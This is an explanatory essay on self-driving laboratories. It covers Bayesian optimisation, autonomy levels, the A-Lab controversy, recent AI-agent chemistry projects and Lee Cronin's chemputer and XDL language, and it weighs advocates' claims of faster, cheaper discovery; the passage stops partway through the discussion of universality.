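# How self-driving laboratory researchers argue for autonomous AI-run experimentation

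## What a self-driving laboratory is and who builds them

A self-driving laboratory (SDL) is a laboratory in which software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Most SDLs in use work on problems in chemistry, materials science and biology, such as finding a better catalyst or a new drug candidate. The name comes from self-driving cars. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist and computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the field's most prominent advocates, told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that the scientist of the future would be like the person in such a car, who still tells it where to go, when and what for, while the car does much of the work.

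Aspuru-Guzik and others argue that machines should run far more of the world's experiments than they do now, because machines would find useful materials faster and more cheaply. To judge that argument, readers need some knowledge of what the machines decide, which varies a good deal between laboratories.

### Automation and autonomy

Chemists have had robots for decades. A liquid handler, for example, dispenses measured volumes into a plate of small wells. It is automated because it carries out fixed instructions. In an autonomous system, the software also decides what to do next. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 paper on shared research facilities, warns that people frequently conflate the two. Even a slow rig that makes five samples a day is autonomous if it picks each one based on the last result, while a robot that works through ten thousand samples overnight from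 a chemist's list is only automated.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) likewise calls automation a self-driving laboratory only when it chooses and interprets experiments in a closed loop, where each result informs the choice of the next experiment without a person deciding every step. King uses "AI Scientist" only for a machine that also forms and revises hypotheses. A self-driving laboratory, in this usage, searches within a domain that people have defined.

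King built two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve, and credits Eve, a drug-screening system from 2015, with establishing the architecture of the modern SDL. The loop itself is older. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), a review from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a 1982 system that separated mixtures of organic compounds, analysed the results and adjusted its solvent blend to improve the separation. The first published system to optimise a chemical reaction in this way appeared in 1988. It used a robotic arm to move materials and a spectrophotometer to follow each reaction, and it raised yields by adjusting the amount of one reagent or the reaction time.

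### One turn of the cycle

Experimental chemistry follows the design-make-test-analyse cycle, in which chemists plan a sample, prepare it, measure it and interpret the result. Tobias and Wahab describe a platform from the Jensen laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that covers all four stages.

At the design stage, the software proposes new molecules based on three target properties: the wavelength of light they absorb most strongly, how readily they dissolve in fat rather than water, and how fast light and oxygen break them down. The platform makes the molecules using a robotic arm, a liquid handler that heats and shakes the mixtures, and a reactor for hotter reactions. A chromatograph separates each mixture into its components and collects the product. To test the product, the platform measures the three properties. At the analysis stage, the measurements go into a database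 that the software uses to propose the next batch of molecules.

Robots can do the making and testing under fixed instructions. A self-driving laboratory is autonomous because it also handles the step from analysis back to design, using the results to decide what to try next.

### Bayesian optimisation and the cocktail machine

The usual tool for that step is Bayesian optimisation, a method that models the results so far and their uncertainty, then uses that model to choose the next experiment. Aspuru-Guzik's first prototype used it to mix drinks. Rinaldi (2025) recounts in *The Magic Lab* that Aspuru-Guzik, then at Harvard, had no access to a laboratory where he could safely mix chemicals. With a student's help, he 3D-printed a frame the size of an espresso machine and connected small pumps to cups of tequila, juices and vinegar. He called the result Bob, for Bayesian Optimized Bartender.

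Bob had no recipes. Students emailed orders, Bob mixed drinks in random ratios, and the students emailed back a score from 0 (perfect) to 4 (terrible). Some early drinks were pure vinegar. Within a couple of hundred orders, Bob had learned to make margaritas well.

Starting at random makes sense when there are no data to favour one recipe over another. Once some scores are in, a Bayesian optimiser fits a model that gives every possible recipe an expected score and a margin of uncertainty. The model is built on the assumption that similar recipes taste similar, so a bad score for one vinegar-heavy drink lowers the expected scores of the others. The margin is wider for recipes that are less like the drinks students have already tasted.

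When choosing the next recipe, the machine has to balance refining the best drink so far against trying something unknown. Suppose lower scores are better and there are two candidates. A small variation on the current favourite has an expected score of 1.0, give or take 0.2. A recipe with far more lime than anyone has tried has an expected score of 1.6, give or take 1.2. A common rule in Bayesian optimisation ranks each recipe by how good it could plausibly be, which is the expected score minus the margin. That gives 0.8 for the variation and 0.4 for the lime recipe, so the machine tries the lime recipe, although a cautious bartender would choose the variation for its better expected score. If the drink is bad, the expected score for limey recipes gets worse and their margin shrinks, so the search returns to the old favourite. If it is good, it becomes the new favourite to refine.

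In symbols, the rule picks the recipe *x* with the lowest value of μ(*x*) − κσ(*x*), where μ is the expected score, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is a number that the programmer sets. The larger κ is, the more the search favors recipes with uncertain scores over those close to what has already worked. As scores accumulate, the uncertainties shrink, and more of the drinks go to refining good recipes.

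In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool used a batched version of the same method to run 688 experiments in eight days, and found improved photocatalysts for making hydrogen from water. Tobias and Wahab point out that its software contained no model of chemical theory. This makes the method easy to start using, but it is also a limit, because the optimiser searches only the space that someone gives it. For example, Bob could not have discovered that a drink needed salt unless somebody had attached a pump for it.

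### AI agents and cloud laboratories

Before language models arrived, building an SDL meant writing software to connect such an optimiser to the robots. In *ChemOS* (2020), a paper from Aspuru-Guzik's circle, Roch, Häse and colleagues offered a portable package for this and said a lack of adequate software was holding the field back. A person still has to put the problem into numbers for the optimiser by choosing the variables, their ranges and what counts as a good score.

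An AI agent loosens that requirement. It is a language model that plans and acts through software tools and, in this field, laboratory instruments. King's examples from 2023 onward are Coscientist, which joined language models to internet search, code execution and laboratory automation, and ChemCrow, which connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools. A chemist can give such a system a goal in a sentence, and it can look up a procedure and write the code to run it. Agents need not replace the older software. Cole (2026), in *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications*, describes an agent that uses a separate tool for each part of the job, from predicting properties to testing the finished device. A Bayesian optimiser can be one of those tools.

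*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a Toronto experiment from November 2026 in which an agent replaced Bob's optimiser between the analysis and design stages. The experiment compared oxidants for making an organic dye, using an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs the molecules in it. Within limits that people had set, the agent submitted measurements, interpreted the spectra, flagged failed experiments and ranked the oxidants. Its ranking matched the one from a conventional script, and organic chemists confirmed its readings of the spectra. In a simulation that replayed the archived data, the agent chose which samples to measure and found the highest-yielding condition at about the seventh sample, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. A Bayesian optimiser would normally beat a random order too. The agent adds the ability to recognise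 a failed reaction from its spectrum, which an optimiser like Bob's cannot do because it receives only a score.

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory where customers order and control experiments over the internet, submitting them as code and getting data back without visiting. It is not self-driving in itself, since the customer may pick every experiment. But a group with a good algorithm and no robots can rent one, and an AI agent can place the orders. Tobias and Wahab note that reports of AI-directed experiments in cloud laboratories have begun to appear, and they find the prospect of such wide access both intriguing and worrying.

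### Levels of autonomy

The field grades its laboratories on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. The version in *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (Tom and colleagues, 2024), a long review in *Chemical Reviews*, scores hardware and software separately, each from 0 to 3.

A hardware score of 0 means manual work, 1 means a single automated task, 2 means an automated workflow of several tasks, and 3 means a laboratory where people only restock, reset and maintain the machines. A software score of 0 means that people choose everything. At 1 the computer picks the experiments for a single cycle, and at 2 it does so over many closed-loop cycles. At 3 it also sets the search space, which is the set of variables and ranges to explore. The overall level is the sum of the two scores if neither exceeds 2, and level 5 requires a 3 on both.

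| Level | One way to reach it | A laboratory that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One automated task; people choose every experiment | Any bench where a liquid handler works from a chemist's list |
| 2 | An automated workflow; people choose every experiment | A three-robot line at Liverpool that grows crystals, prepares samples and X-rays them, run for one cycle as a demonstration |
| 3 | One automated task; software chooses over many cycles | A 2022 system that optimised a common carbon-joining reaction while people loaded the vials and analysed the products |
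| 4 | An automated workflow; software chooses over many cycles | The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders |
| 5 | A fully automated laboratory; software also sets the search space | None when the review appeared |

Tobias and Wahab rate the A-Lab level 4; the lower ratings come from applying the rubric to the descriptions of the other systems. The ratings are less precise than they look. Liverpool's mobile robot is level 3 on a second scale that Tobias and Wahab include, while Cole lists its photocatalyst search among the level 4 successes. Bob was level 3 by the rubric, which suggests that the scale leaves out a lot.

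Tom and colleagues thought level 5 was unattainable at the time, and Cole was still repeating that judgement in August 2026. Work published that autumn has made part of that judgement out of date. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Arai (2026) describes language-model agents that generated and rejected their own research questions, derived a theoretical result about how quantum spins in diamond respond to microwave pulses, and designed experiments to test it. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements then showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents therefore treated the result as inconclusive, changed the protocol and ran the experiment again without relaxing the criteria for success. The second run supported the theory. To earn the rubric's top software score, a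 system must choose the research question as well as the experiments.

The hardware side of level 5 is harder to claim, at least in chemistry and biology, where a machine has to handle liquids and powders as well as send pulses to a sample. In October 2026, a Chinese newspaper report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), covered a Google agent that designed molecules, tested them on a liquid-handling robot and revised its designs. At one point the system mistook a molecule for an improvement. After adding controls, it found that the molecule did not recognise its target and changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. A month later, *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) reported that a Toronto team's AI had built a digital twin (a working software copy)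 of a laboratory and completed real chemistry experiments. The software side of level 5 can no longer be called unattainable, but no chemistry laboratory yet runs with people only restocking and repairing it.

### The people and their interests

Toronto has one of the largest concentrations of self-driving laboratories in the world. Aspuru-Guzik decided to leave Harvard after Donald Trump's election and moved to Toronto in 2018 with about 40 students and staff. He founded the Acceleration Consortium, a network of universities, companies and government bodies that launched in 2021. The Logic's *University of Toronto gets nearly $200M for AI-driven labs* puts its federal grant at C$199.5 million. The consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), which covers the third of the grant's seven years, lists over 100 researchers worldwide and 50 self-driving labs at the university. Rinaldi had counted 32 labs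 there in April 2025. Seven of the consortium's facilities are meant for shared use. The consortium says it is still in its build phase, so these figures measure capacity more than discoveries.

Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, leads a group that built the chemputer, a modular robot that makes molecules by running chemical procedures written as code. Gerbrand Ceder leads the work on the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. For each target compound, the A-Lab proposes up to five recipes using data from the literature, mixes and heats the powders, identifies the product by X-ray diffraction and searches for a better route. Tobias and Wahab report that it made 71 to 74% of its targets, though other chemists have disputed the results.

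Several of these researchers stand to gain commercially if self-driving laboratories catch on. Aspuru-Guzik has co-founded four AI and quantum start-ups, and Cronin founded Chemify, which commercialises the chemputer approach. The consortium works with IBM, Merck and, according to Acceleration Consortium's *A year in review*, BASF and Unilever. Their forecasts of faster and cheaper discovery are partly forecasts about their own products, and deserve the same scrutiny as any vendor's.

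## The case for letting machines choose the experiments

Aspuru-Guzik begins his argument with the number of possible molecules. In 2019 he told Communications of the ACM that chemists could in principle make between 10⁶⁰ and 10¹⁸⁰ medium-sized molecules, compared with about 10⁸² atoms in the visible universe. Most of those molecules would be useless, but he expects the rest to include better drugs and materials for solar power and batteries.

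Faster robots make little difference when chemical space is this large. Molecule.one (2025), a chemistry company, reported that its automated laboratory was running 12,000 tiny reactions a week. A million laboratories working at that rate for a billion years would get through about 6 × 10²⁰ reactions, a negligible number compared with 10⁶⁰ possible molecules. The size of chemical space is therefore a reason to choose experiments well. It favours autonomy only if software chooses better than chemists, who already use theory and look near molecules that work.

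Roch (2025) thinks chemists often choose experiments badly, because traditional industrial research tends to vary one factor at a time. Suppose a reaction would work best with more heat and less catalyst, but making either change alone lowers the yield. A chemist who tests the changes separately would conclude that the original recipe was best. An optimiser that changes both together can find the better recipe. A chemist can also find it using design of experiments, a statistical method that varies several factors at once, so this method is a fairer comparison for the optimiser. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry*, hold that self-driving laboratories beat this method too, at least when they retrain their model after every experiment.

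Advocates also argue that the research is urgent. Aspuru-Guzik believes that if humans can change the climate, they can also stop changing it by inventing better materials, and Rinaldi lists artificial organs and cancer treatments for individual patients among the longer-term hopes. If a better battery arrives ten years sooner, people can use it for ten more years. That is a good reason to speed up research, but it supports hiring more chemists as much as it supports building autonomous labs.

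### Bias, records, hazards and access

Aspuru-Guzik considers human intuition useful but very biased. He compares the software to a small child who finds a lost pen where its parent never thought to look, because ignorance sometimes helps. The comparison suits an optimiser like Bob's, which starts with no assumptions about cocktails, but it suits an AI agent less well, because a language model learns its chemistry from what chemists publish, which is mostly what worked. Chemists' habits also shape the search space they give an optimiser.

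Record-keeping is probably a stronger argument, though a less glamorous one. A machine can log every run, including the failures that chemists rarely write up, and a model can't learn where a reaction stops working without them. Machines should also repeat a procedure more exactly than people do, but few groups have shown that theirs do. Of the 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani surveyed, 71% gave no figures for the precision of their equipment. Precision matters a great deal in optimisation. When the two researchers added random noise to a simulated search over six variables, the software found worse answers and its model became less accurate. They warn that running more experiments often cannot make up for poor precision.

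Robots can also keep people away from dangerous work. Volk and Abolhasani add that accidents are easier to contain when a machine works with very small volumes, so a laboratory can risk reactions whose outcome is hard to predict.

The Acceleration Consortium makes its work more accessible by writing its software in the open-source language Python, publishing many papers in free journals and selling inexpensive courses. Rinaldi mentions someone in Spain who sent Aspuru-Guzik a picture of a home-made self-driving laboratory. Aspuru-Guzik hopes that each new laboratory will cost less than the last and add data that the others can learn from. However, the machine Rinaldi saw in Toronto had cost millions of dollars, and laboratories that use free code still have to buy hardware such as robot arms.

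### The 2019 forecast

In 2019 Aspuru-Guzik said that a new material took ten years and $10 million. He wanted to cut that to one year and $1 million by around 2025. In 2025 Rinaldi gave the starting point as 20 years and roughly $100 million. The goal was still one year and $1 million, but Rinaldi set no date for it, saying only that self-driving laboratories could "eventually" reach it.

Between 2019 and 2025, the promised saving grew from tenfold in both time and money to twentyfold in time and a hundredfold in money. Neither article names a material that anyone has made with those savings. The increase may partly reflect a wider scope, because the 2019 figure was for making a new material and the 2025 figure covers everything up to a market-ready product. If so, the new promise depends on much more than laboratory work.

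Individual tasks have sped up a lot, though speeding up one task tenfold does not make a whole programme ten times faster. By 2019 Aspuru-Guzik's system had tuned overnight some experimental settings that had taken people a few months. Milica Radisic, a tissue engineer in the consortium, told Rinaldi that her laboratory had gone from 120 tissue samples a day to 1,200.

### A hundred times more chemists

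Aspuru-Guzik also asked Rinaldi to imagine that every chemist became ten times more productive and the work cost a tenth as much. He said this would be "like we have 100 times more chemists in the world."

Whether that multiplication is valid depends on what "cost" means. Suppose a chemist costs $200,000 a year, including equipment and materials, and produces ten results, at $20,000 each. If the same chemist produces 100 results for the same money, each one costs $2,000. The cost per result has fallen tenfold only because productivity rose tenfold, so multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice.

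To get a factor of 100, the annual cost of keeping that chemist at work must also fall, from $200,000 to $20,000. Smaller samples and cheaper robots would help, and those savings are separate from productivity. But $20,000 would not cover most chemists' salaries, even if the equipment and chemicals were free. If the cost did fall that far, funders would still have to spend all the savings on more chemists and laboratories to get 100 times the results. If they kept the same number of chemists and saved the money, the world would get ten times the results for a tenth of the money, which would be wonderful but not like having 100 times more chemists.

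### What faster experiments leave untouched

The A-Lab now runs its cycles at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. Suppose developing a new material takes ten years, and experiments take up 40% of that time. Running the experiments 100 times faster would cut those four years to about two weeks, but development would still take about six years because the rest of the work would be no faster.

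In general, if experiments take up a fraction *f* of a programme and run *s* times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 100, the overall speed-up is 1.66. Infinitely fast experiments would only raise it to 1.67. For the same hundredfold speed-up in experiments to make the whole programme ten times faster, experiments would have to take up about 91% of the original ten years. If they take up only four years, the other six would have to be cut to less than one.

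Those years might be spent raising money, testing safety, or working out how to make the material by the tonne. Volk and Abolhasani point out that many processes developed on tiny samples are hard to scale up. An advocate could reply that a better search finds better candidates, so fewer fail in the later stages. That could save years, but someone would have to follow the candidates through those stages to show it, because counting experiments per day doesn't measure how candidates do later.

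### What the laboratories have found

The machine that Rinaldi saw in Toronto had taken part in an international search for organic laser materials, whose results Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. Five laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia shared one closed loop. Planning software in the cloud chose molecules, and each laboratory did its part of the making or measuring without waiting for the others to finish. The network found 21 new materials that matched or beat the best known ones. The team then made a larger batch of a leading candidate and confirmed its performance in a thin film.

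Aspuru-Guzik considered the laboratory itself the main result, and called it the project he had come to Canada to build. That seems the right way to read the study, which showed that robots on three continents can work on one search and find good molecules. It did not compare the network with a team of chemists looking for laser materials in the usual way, so it cannot show how much time the software saved.

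In November 2023 Ceder's group reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The software identified each product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave at University College London and Leslie Schoop at Princeton, soon objected that the patterns did not support many of the identifications. They argued that many of the products were probably known compounds with their metal atoms jumbled, while the A-Lab's analysis was based on ordered versions that would have been new.

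About two years later, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the platform that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked this second analysis. The success rate falls from 71% to 63% if only the 36 confirmed successes count and the dropped compound also comes off the list of targets.

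The correction weakens the claim of discovery much more than the claim of automation. A robot that makes 36 compounds from predicted recipes is impressive even if chemists already knew some of them, because known compounds are a fair test of whether it can make things, though they are no evidence that it discovers things faster. The dispute was also about interpretation, the stage that an autonomous laboratory takes over from people, and people had to settle it by hand.

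### An AI picks the question

In two 2026 projects, Molecule.one gave AI systems a bigger part in deciding what to study. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the two companies connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which runs an automated laboratory. They asked the system to improve one of several important types of reaction. It chose a version of Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen. This version gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules common in medicines, and the system suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. The suggestion surprised chemists, which gives some support to Aspuru-Guzik's lost-pen argument, even though this software had been trained on plenty of chemistry.

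Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the system used the results of the first round to propose the second. The average yield, meaning the share of starting material that becomes the desired product, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand at a larger scale with 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield went up for 11 of the pairs and more than doubled for eight.

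People did much of the work. They wrote the prompts that steered the system and graded its ideas, and they chose four proposals to test from those it ranked highest. They told it to avoid a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants, and helped prepare the reagents. OpenAI therefore calls the project near-autonomous, and says it does not show that AI can run a chemistry research programme from end to end.

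OpenAI also compares the 10,080 reactions to more than a decade's work for a chemist who runs three a day. Without days off, the chemist would finish in just over nine years, so the comparison holds only if the chemist takes weekends off. More importantly, a good chemist would not run all 10,080. Someone who suspected that TEMPO would help could learn a lot from 50 well-chosen reactions, although 50 would be too few to show how widely the effect holds.

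The second project took 31 days. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that Google's Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated a new chemical process. It links amines and aldehydes, two common kinds of molecule, through a nitrogen atom, then removes the nitrogen in the same pot, leaving a carbon-to-carbon link. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, most of the products do not appear in two large catalogues of molecules that suppliers offer to make. This suggests that the process can make molecules that existing methods can't, though a molecule can also be missing from a catalogue because there is no demand for it. The AI helped choose the area of chemistry, planned and ran the experiments and analysed the results, but the project would still have failed without people.

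Moving from improving a process to inventing one, a more ambitious goal, took about five months. The two projects tackled different problems, and nobody knows how long either would have taken a team of chemists, so the OpenAI project's three-month duration doesn't show that the work got three times faster.

### What a fair comparison needs

Volk and Abolhasani ask every group to report how much of the loop runs without people, how long the system lasts, how fast and how precisely it works, how much material it uses, what range of experiments it can run, and how efficiently it finds good answers. They also want groups to separate what a system has done from what it could do in theory. One of their reactors could take 1,200 measurements an hour, but took only about 100 on the slower reactions they were studying. It could run for a month without cleaning, but one ingredient spoiled after two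 days, so someone had to make more.

To measure how well software chooses experiments, researchers who surveyed 17 studies recommend testing it against other algorithms, with repeats, or at least against random choice. They found that 65% of the studies made no such comparison. They also noticed that problems with more variables did not seem to take more experiments to solve. They would have expected a link, and suspect that many of the groups stopped before finding the best answer available.

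Beating random choice is much easier than beating a chemist. A proper test would give the same problem, budget and deadline to three groups: chemists working by hand, chemists choosing experiments for a robot, and software choosing experiments for an identical robot. Comparing the two teams of chemists would show how much the robot helps, and comparing the software with the chemists who have a robot would show how much autonomy adds. Published speed-ups almost always combine the two effects. The test should also count the months engineers spend getting the robot to work.

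### The engineering behind each new procedure

Researchers in the field attribute much of its slow progress to those months. In *onepot CORE*, Tyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that making molecules is the main bottleneck in early drug discovery because synthesis is slow, costly and hard to automate across different kinds of molecule. They work for a company that sells automated synthesis, but people who don't sell it report similar trouble. Robots are good with liquids and much worse with powders. Sisson writes that the A-Lab's team once had to rig up a fake finger so its robots could start a machine. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told TechCrunch that laboratory work is built around people, and that details nobody had noticed get in the way when a machine has to do it.

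The economic case for self-driving laboratories is weaker if every new kind of experiment needs specialists to connect instruments and write software. A laboratory then pays off only when it runs the same kind of experiment many times, and much of chemistry doesn't involve that much repetition.

In November 2026, Aspuru-Guzik's group described a system that uses GPT-6 Astra to do the engineering (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Building Labs*). A researcher gives it a goal, photographs of the laboratory and the details of its instruments. The system builds a digital twin, works out which skills the robots lack, and practises them in simulation and then on the real equipment, within safety limits. Working through each action with the language model proved too slow for chemistry, so the system saves a successful routine as an ordinary program and uses the model again only when something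 unexpected happens.

In the main test, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. It wrote 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, which filled a plate of 96 small wells. A robot arm carried the plate to a sealing machine, then to an instrument that heated it and measured the glow for eight hours. The experiment covered 48 combinations of acidity and ingredient ratios. The brightest wells were at pH 10.

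The system developed for itself the skills the arm needed to place the plate to within millimetres, which was a real advance in setting up a laboratory. But the plan was fixed in advance and no result influenced a later choice, so the experiment was not self-driving. The best wells had the highest pH on the plate, and a closed loop would normally have tried a higher pH next. People approved the plan and mixed the stock solutions by hand in fume hoods, including the toxic cadmium one, so they still did the hazardous part.

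A second test used a Dutch platform that runs reactions under light in narrow tubes. In about 90 minutes, the system built a digital twin and a model of the platform's 28 fluid channels. After calibration, it predicted to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would reach points downstream. But an operator had to help the system work out how far to lower a needle, because it could not judge this from the cameras. During development, some instruments failed without reporting an error, and people had to settle disagreements between agents.

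Bai and colleagues think the case for such systems is strongest where engineers cannot easily go, such as contaminated sites or laboratories in space. For an ordinary chemistry department, the case depends on cost, but they did not time the system against a team of automation engineers. They say the next step is to measure whether the system needs less engineering and less human help with each new task.

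## Lee Cronin's case for chemistry written as code

Cronin also wants machines to run the experimental loop, but he thinks chemistry needs a common programming language first. In an essay for the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he points out that an AI can design a thousand hypothetical drugs overnight, but a chemist may still have to work out by hand how to make each one. "Design has gone digital, making has not," he writes. He compares chemists to chefs who each make a soufflé their own way.

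With such a language, a chemist would write a synthesis once, as a program, and any machine with suitable equipment could run it. Software that chooses experiments could then write and edit these programs. Cronin calls running such programs chemputation and dates the idea to 2012. In *Chemputer and chemputation*, Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2026) complain that other groups' self-driving laboratories encode their chemistry "from the hardware up", so each procedure is tied to one machine. They compare a DNA synthesiser to an abacus, which does one kind of job well but can't do another unless someone rebuilds it, and they intend the chemputer to be the equivalent of a computer.

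### From a published procedure to a running robot

The chemputer uses pumps and valves to move liquids between modules for tasks such as heating, filtering and separating. In *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system*, Steiner, Wolf and colleagues (2019) used it to make three medicines, including diphenhydramine hydrochloride, the sleep aid sold as Nytol. Chemistry World reported that the machine completed that drug's four-step synthesis in 77 hours without human intervention, with a yield of 58%.

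That automation took a lot of programming, because someone had to translate each procedure by hand into low-level commands that no other robot could use. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) describes software built to do most of that work.

A chemist making diphenhydramine with the newer software would start by pasting the published procedure into a program called SynthReader. The program compares the text with 16,582 patterns of wording to pick out the chemicals, quantities and actions, then writes them in XDL, the Chemical Description Language (the X is a Greek chi, pronounced "kai"). If a paper says that someone added acetic acid with stirring and heated the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours, the XDL version has an Add step and a Heat step with those details. The steps refer to a "reactor" without specifying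 whose it is or what kind. The 2020 version of XDL had 44 kinds of step.

The chemist then reads the translation, which appears on screen as English sentences, and corrects any mistakes. Mehr and colleagues warn against trusting the software blindly, because it will always misread some sentences.

The software then checks that the robot has the hardware the program needs, such as a filter or a reactor that can reach 87 °C. It compares the program with a map of the robot that shows every vessel, pump and heater and how they connect, and reports anything missing. If nothing is missing, it assigns each step to a piece of equipment and breaks it down into commands for pumps and valves. It also adds steps that published procedures leave out, such as rinsing the shared tubing between chemicals. Finally, the chemist connects the right bottles in the right places and starts the run.

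Mehr and colleagues made 12 compounds this way, including the anaesthetic lidocaine, with a yield of 53%. This was still automation.

They also ran SynthReader on 559 published procedures to see what equipment each would need. It failed completely on 36. Of the other 523, about 60% needed only the six most basic modules, and a robot with all 13 would have the equipment for 521. The survey supports Cronin's case by showing that chemists use a fairly small set of operations, but it doesn't show that the translated programs would work, because nobody ran them.

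### Testing the programs

In 2022 Cronin's group published a database of reactions in XDL. According to the review *Transforming organic chemistry research paradigms* (2023), it covers 100 molecules chosen to represent the range of modern organic synthesis. The group says chemputers have successfully run more than 50 of the entries. This was automation too, and it was useful because a chemist who downloads one of those entries knows it has worked on a robot at least once.

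Those runs provide little evidence about whether the code works on other kinds of robot. Mehr and colleagues had already used XDL on a second Glasgow machine with a completely different set of commands, although that machine could not heat or filter and so could run only some procedures. By 2026 Cronin and colleagues counted at least 12 platforms that had used XDL. A stricter test is to run the same program on different robots and compare the products. Rauschen, Guy, Hein and Cronin took up this problem in a 2024 paper on repeatability.

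The early programs were also rigid. A robot told to heat a mixture for 15 hours would do so even if the reaction had finished after three. Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, added steps that depend on a measurement. For example, the robot can check the color of the liquid in a reactor and stop the reaction only if the liquid is red. Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis*, had already added variables, loops and reusable "blueprints", which let a chemist write a type of reaction once and apply it to different ingredients. They used these features in 13 automated runs to make three catalysts and then use them in reactions.

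A program that reacts to a colour change is more flexible, but it still doesn't choose the next experiment. *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (Leonov, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemputer that does. The group fitted it with seven sensors, which could detect when a reaction had finished or a critical part had failed. They also connected instruments that analysed the products, and used the results to adjust the conditions for the next attempt. This closed loop improved yields by up to 50%, and the group also reported two new reactions.

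Cronin was interested in letting machines choose experiments well before this. Chemistry World's *Robotic system can autonomously carry out and analyse chemical reactions* describes an earlier Glasgow robot that had no target molecule and used live measurements to decide which reactions to pursue. Cronin said the aim was to follow "the reaction rather than the molecule". His case for a common language is therefore about what to build first, and he does not object to autonomy.

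### Language models and unwritten know-how

Published procedures leave out a lot that a trained chemist would know. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, replaced SynthReader's fixed patterns with a set of AI agents based on GPT-4o. One agent extracts procedures from a paper, another looks for gaps and ambiguities, and a third writes the XDL. Three checks then test whether the code is valid, matches the original text, and can run on a simulated robot. If the program fails, the agent uses the error messages to correct the code, for up to six rounds, but this loop does not choose experiments.

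Of 150 procedures, 149 became valid XDL and 142 passed all three checks. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But a program can pass the checks and still be wrong. When the researchers removed the system's reference data, it produced a program that passed even though it set too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution.

Missing information may be a harder problem. The agents extracted 717 procedures from scientific papers and marked 201 of them, or 28%, as incomplete. That share is a rough estimate, because people checked a small sample of the labels and found only about two-thirds of them correct.

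The group then tried six syntheses on real robots, and the agents had to make some guesses. One procedure required lifting the flask halfway out of a hot oil bath, which the chemputer can't do, so the agent lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C. Another required adding a liquid drop by drop, and the agent allowed ten minutes for this. Both guesses are sensible, but a chemist adding the drops by hand would slow down if the flask got too warm.

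Five of the syntheses worked. In the sixth, the starting material didn't react at all. The published text said to extract the product 30 times, which the agent suspected was a misprint and changed to three. This can't have caused the failure, since extraction comes after the reaction, and a chemist who followed the text closely couldn't get it to work either. Pagel and colleagues classed the procedure as not reproducible without substantial changes. That is useful to know about a published result, but it doesn't show whether the chemistry was wrong or the description left something out.

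### Can a chemputer make anything?

Cronin's much bigger claim is that the chemputer is universal. He and his colleagues say they have proved that one reconfigurable machine can, in principle, make detectable amounts of any stable molecule that chemists can isolate.

The argument first reduces all laboratory work to four operations: adding matter, removing matter, adding energy and removing energy. Distillation, for example, means heating a liquid, drawing off the vapour, cooling it and collecting what condenses. The argument then uses induction. Suppose the machine can make every molecule that takes *k* steps. A molecule that takes *k* + 1 steps has a precursor that takes *k*, and some reaction turns that precursor into the target. The machine can run that reaction, so it can make the target too, and so on for any finite number of steps.

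Errors complicate this, because every step spoils some of the molecules. If a fraction ε goes wrong at each step, the number of molecules the machine has to start with is

*N* = φ / (1 − ε)^*a*,

where φ is the number of perfect copies needed for detection and *a* is the assembly index. The assembly index is the smallest number of joining operations that could build the molecule's structure, if parts already built can be used again. It is usually different from the number of steps in a laboratory synthesis. With a 5% error rate and an index of 20, only 36% of the molecules come out perfect. Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2024), in *Chemputer and Chemputation*, an earlier version of the paper, therefore made universality conditional on error correction that keeps each step accurate enough.

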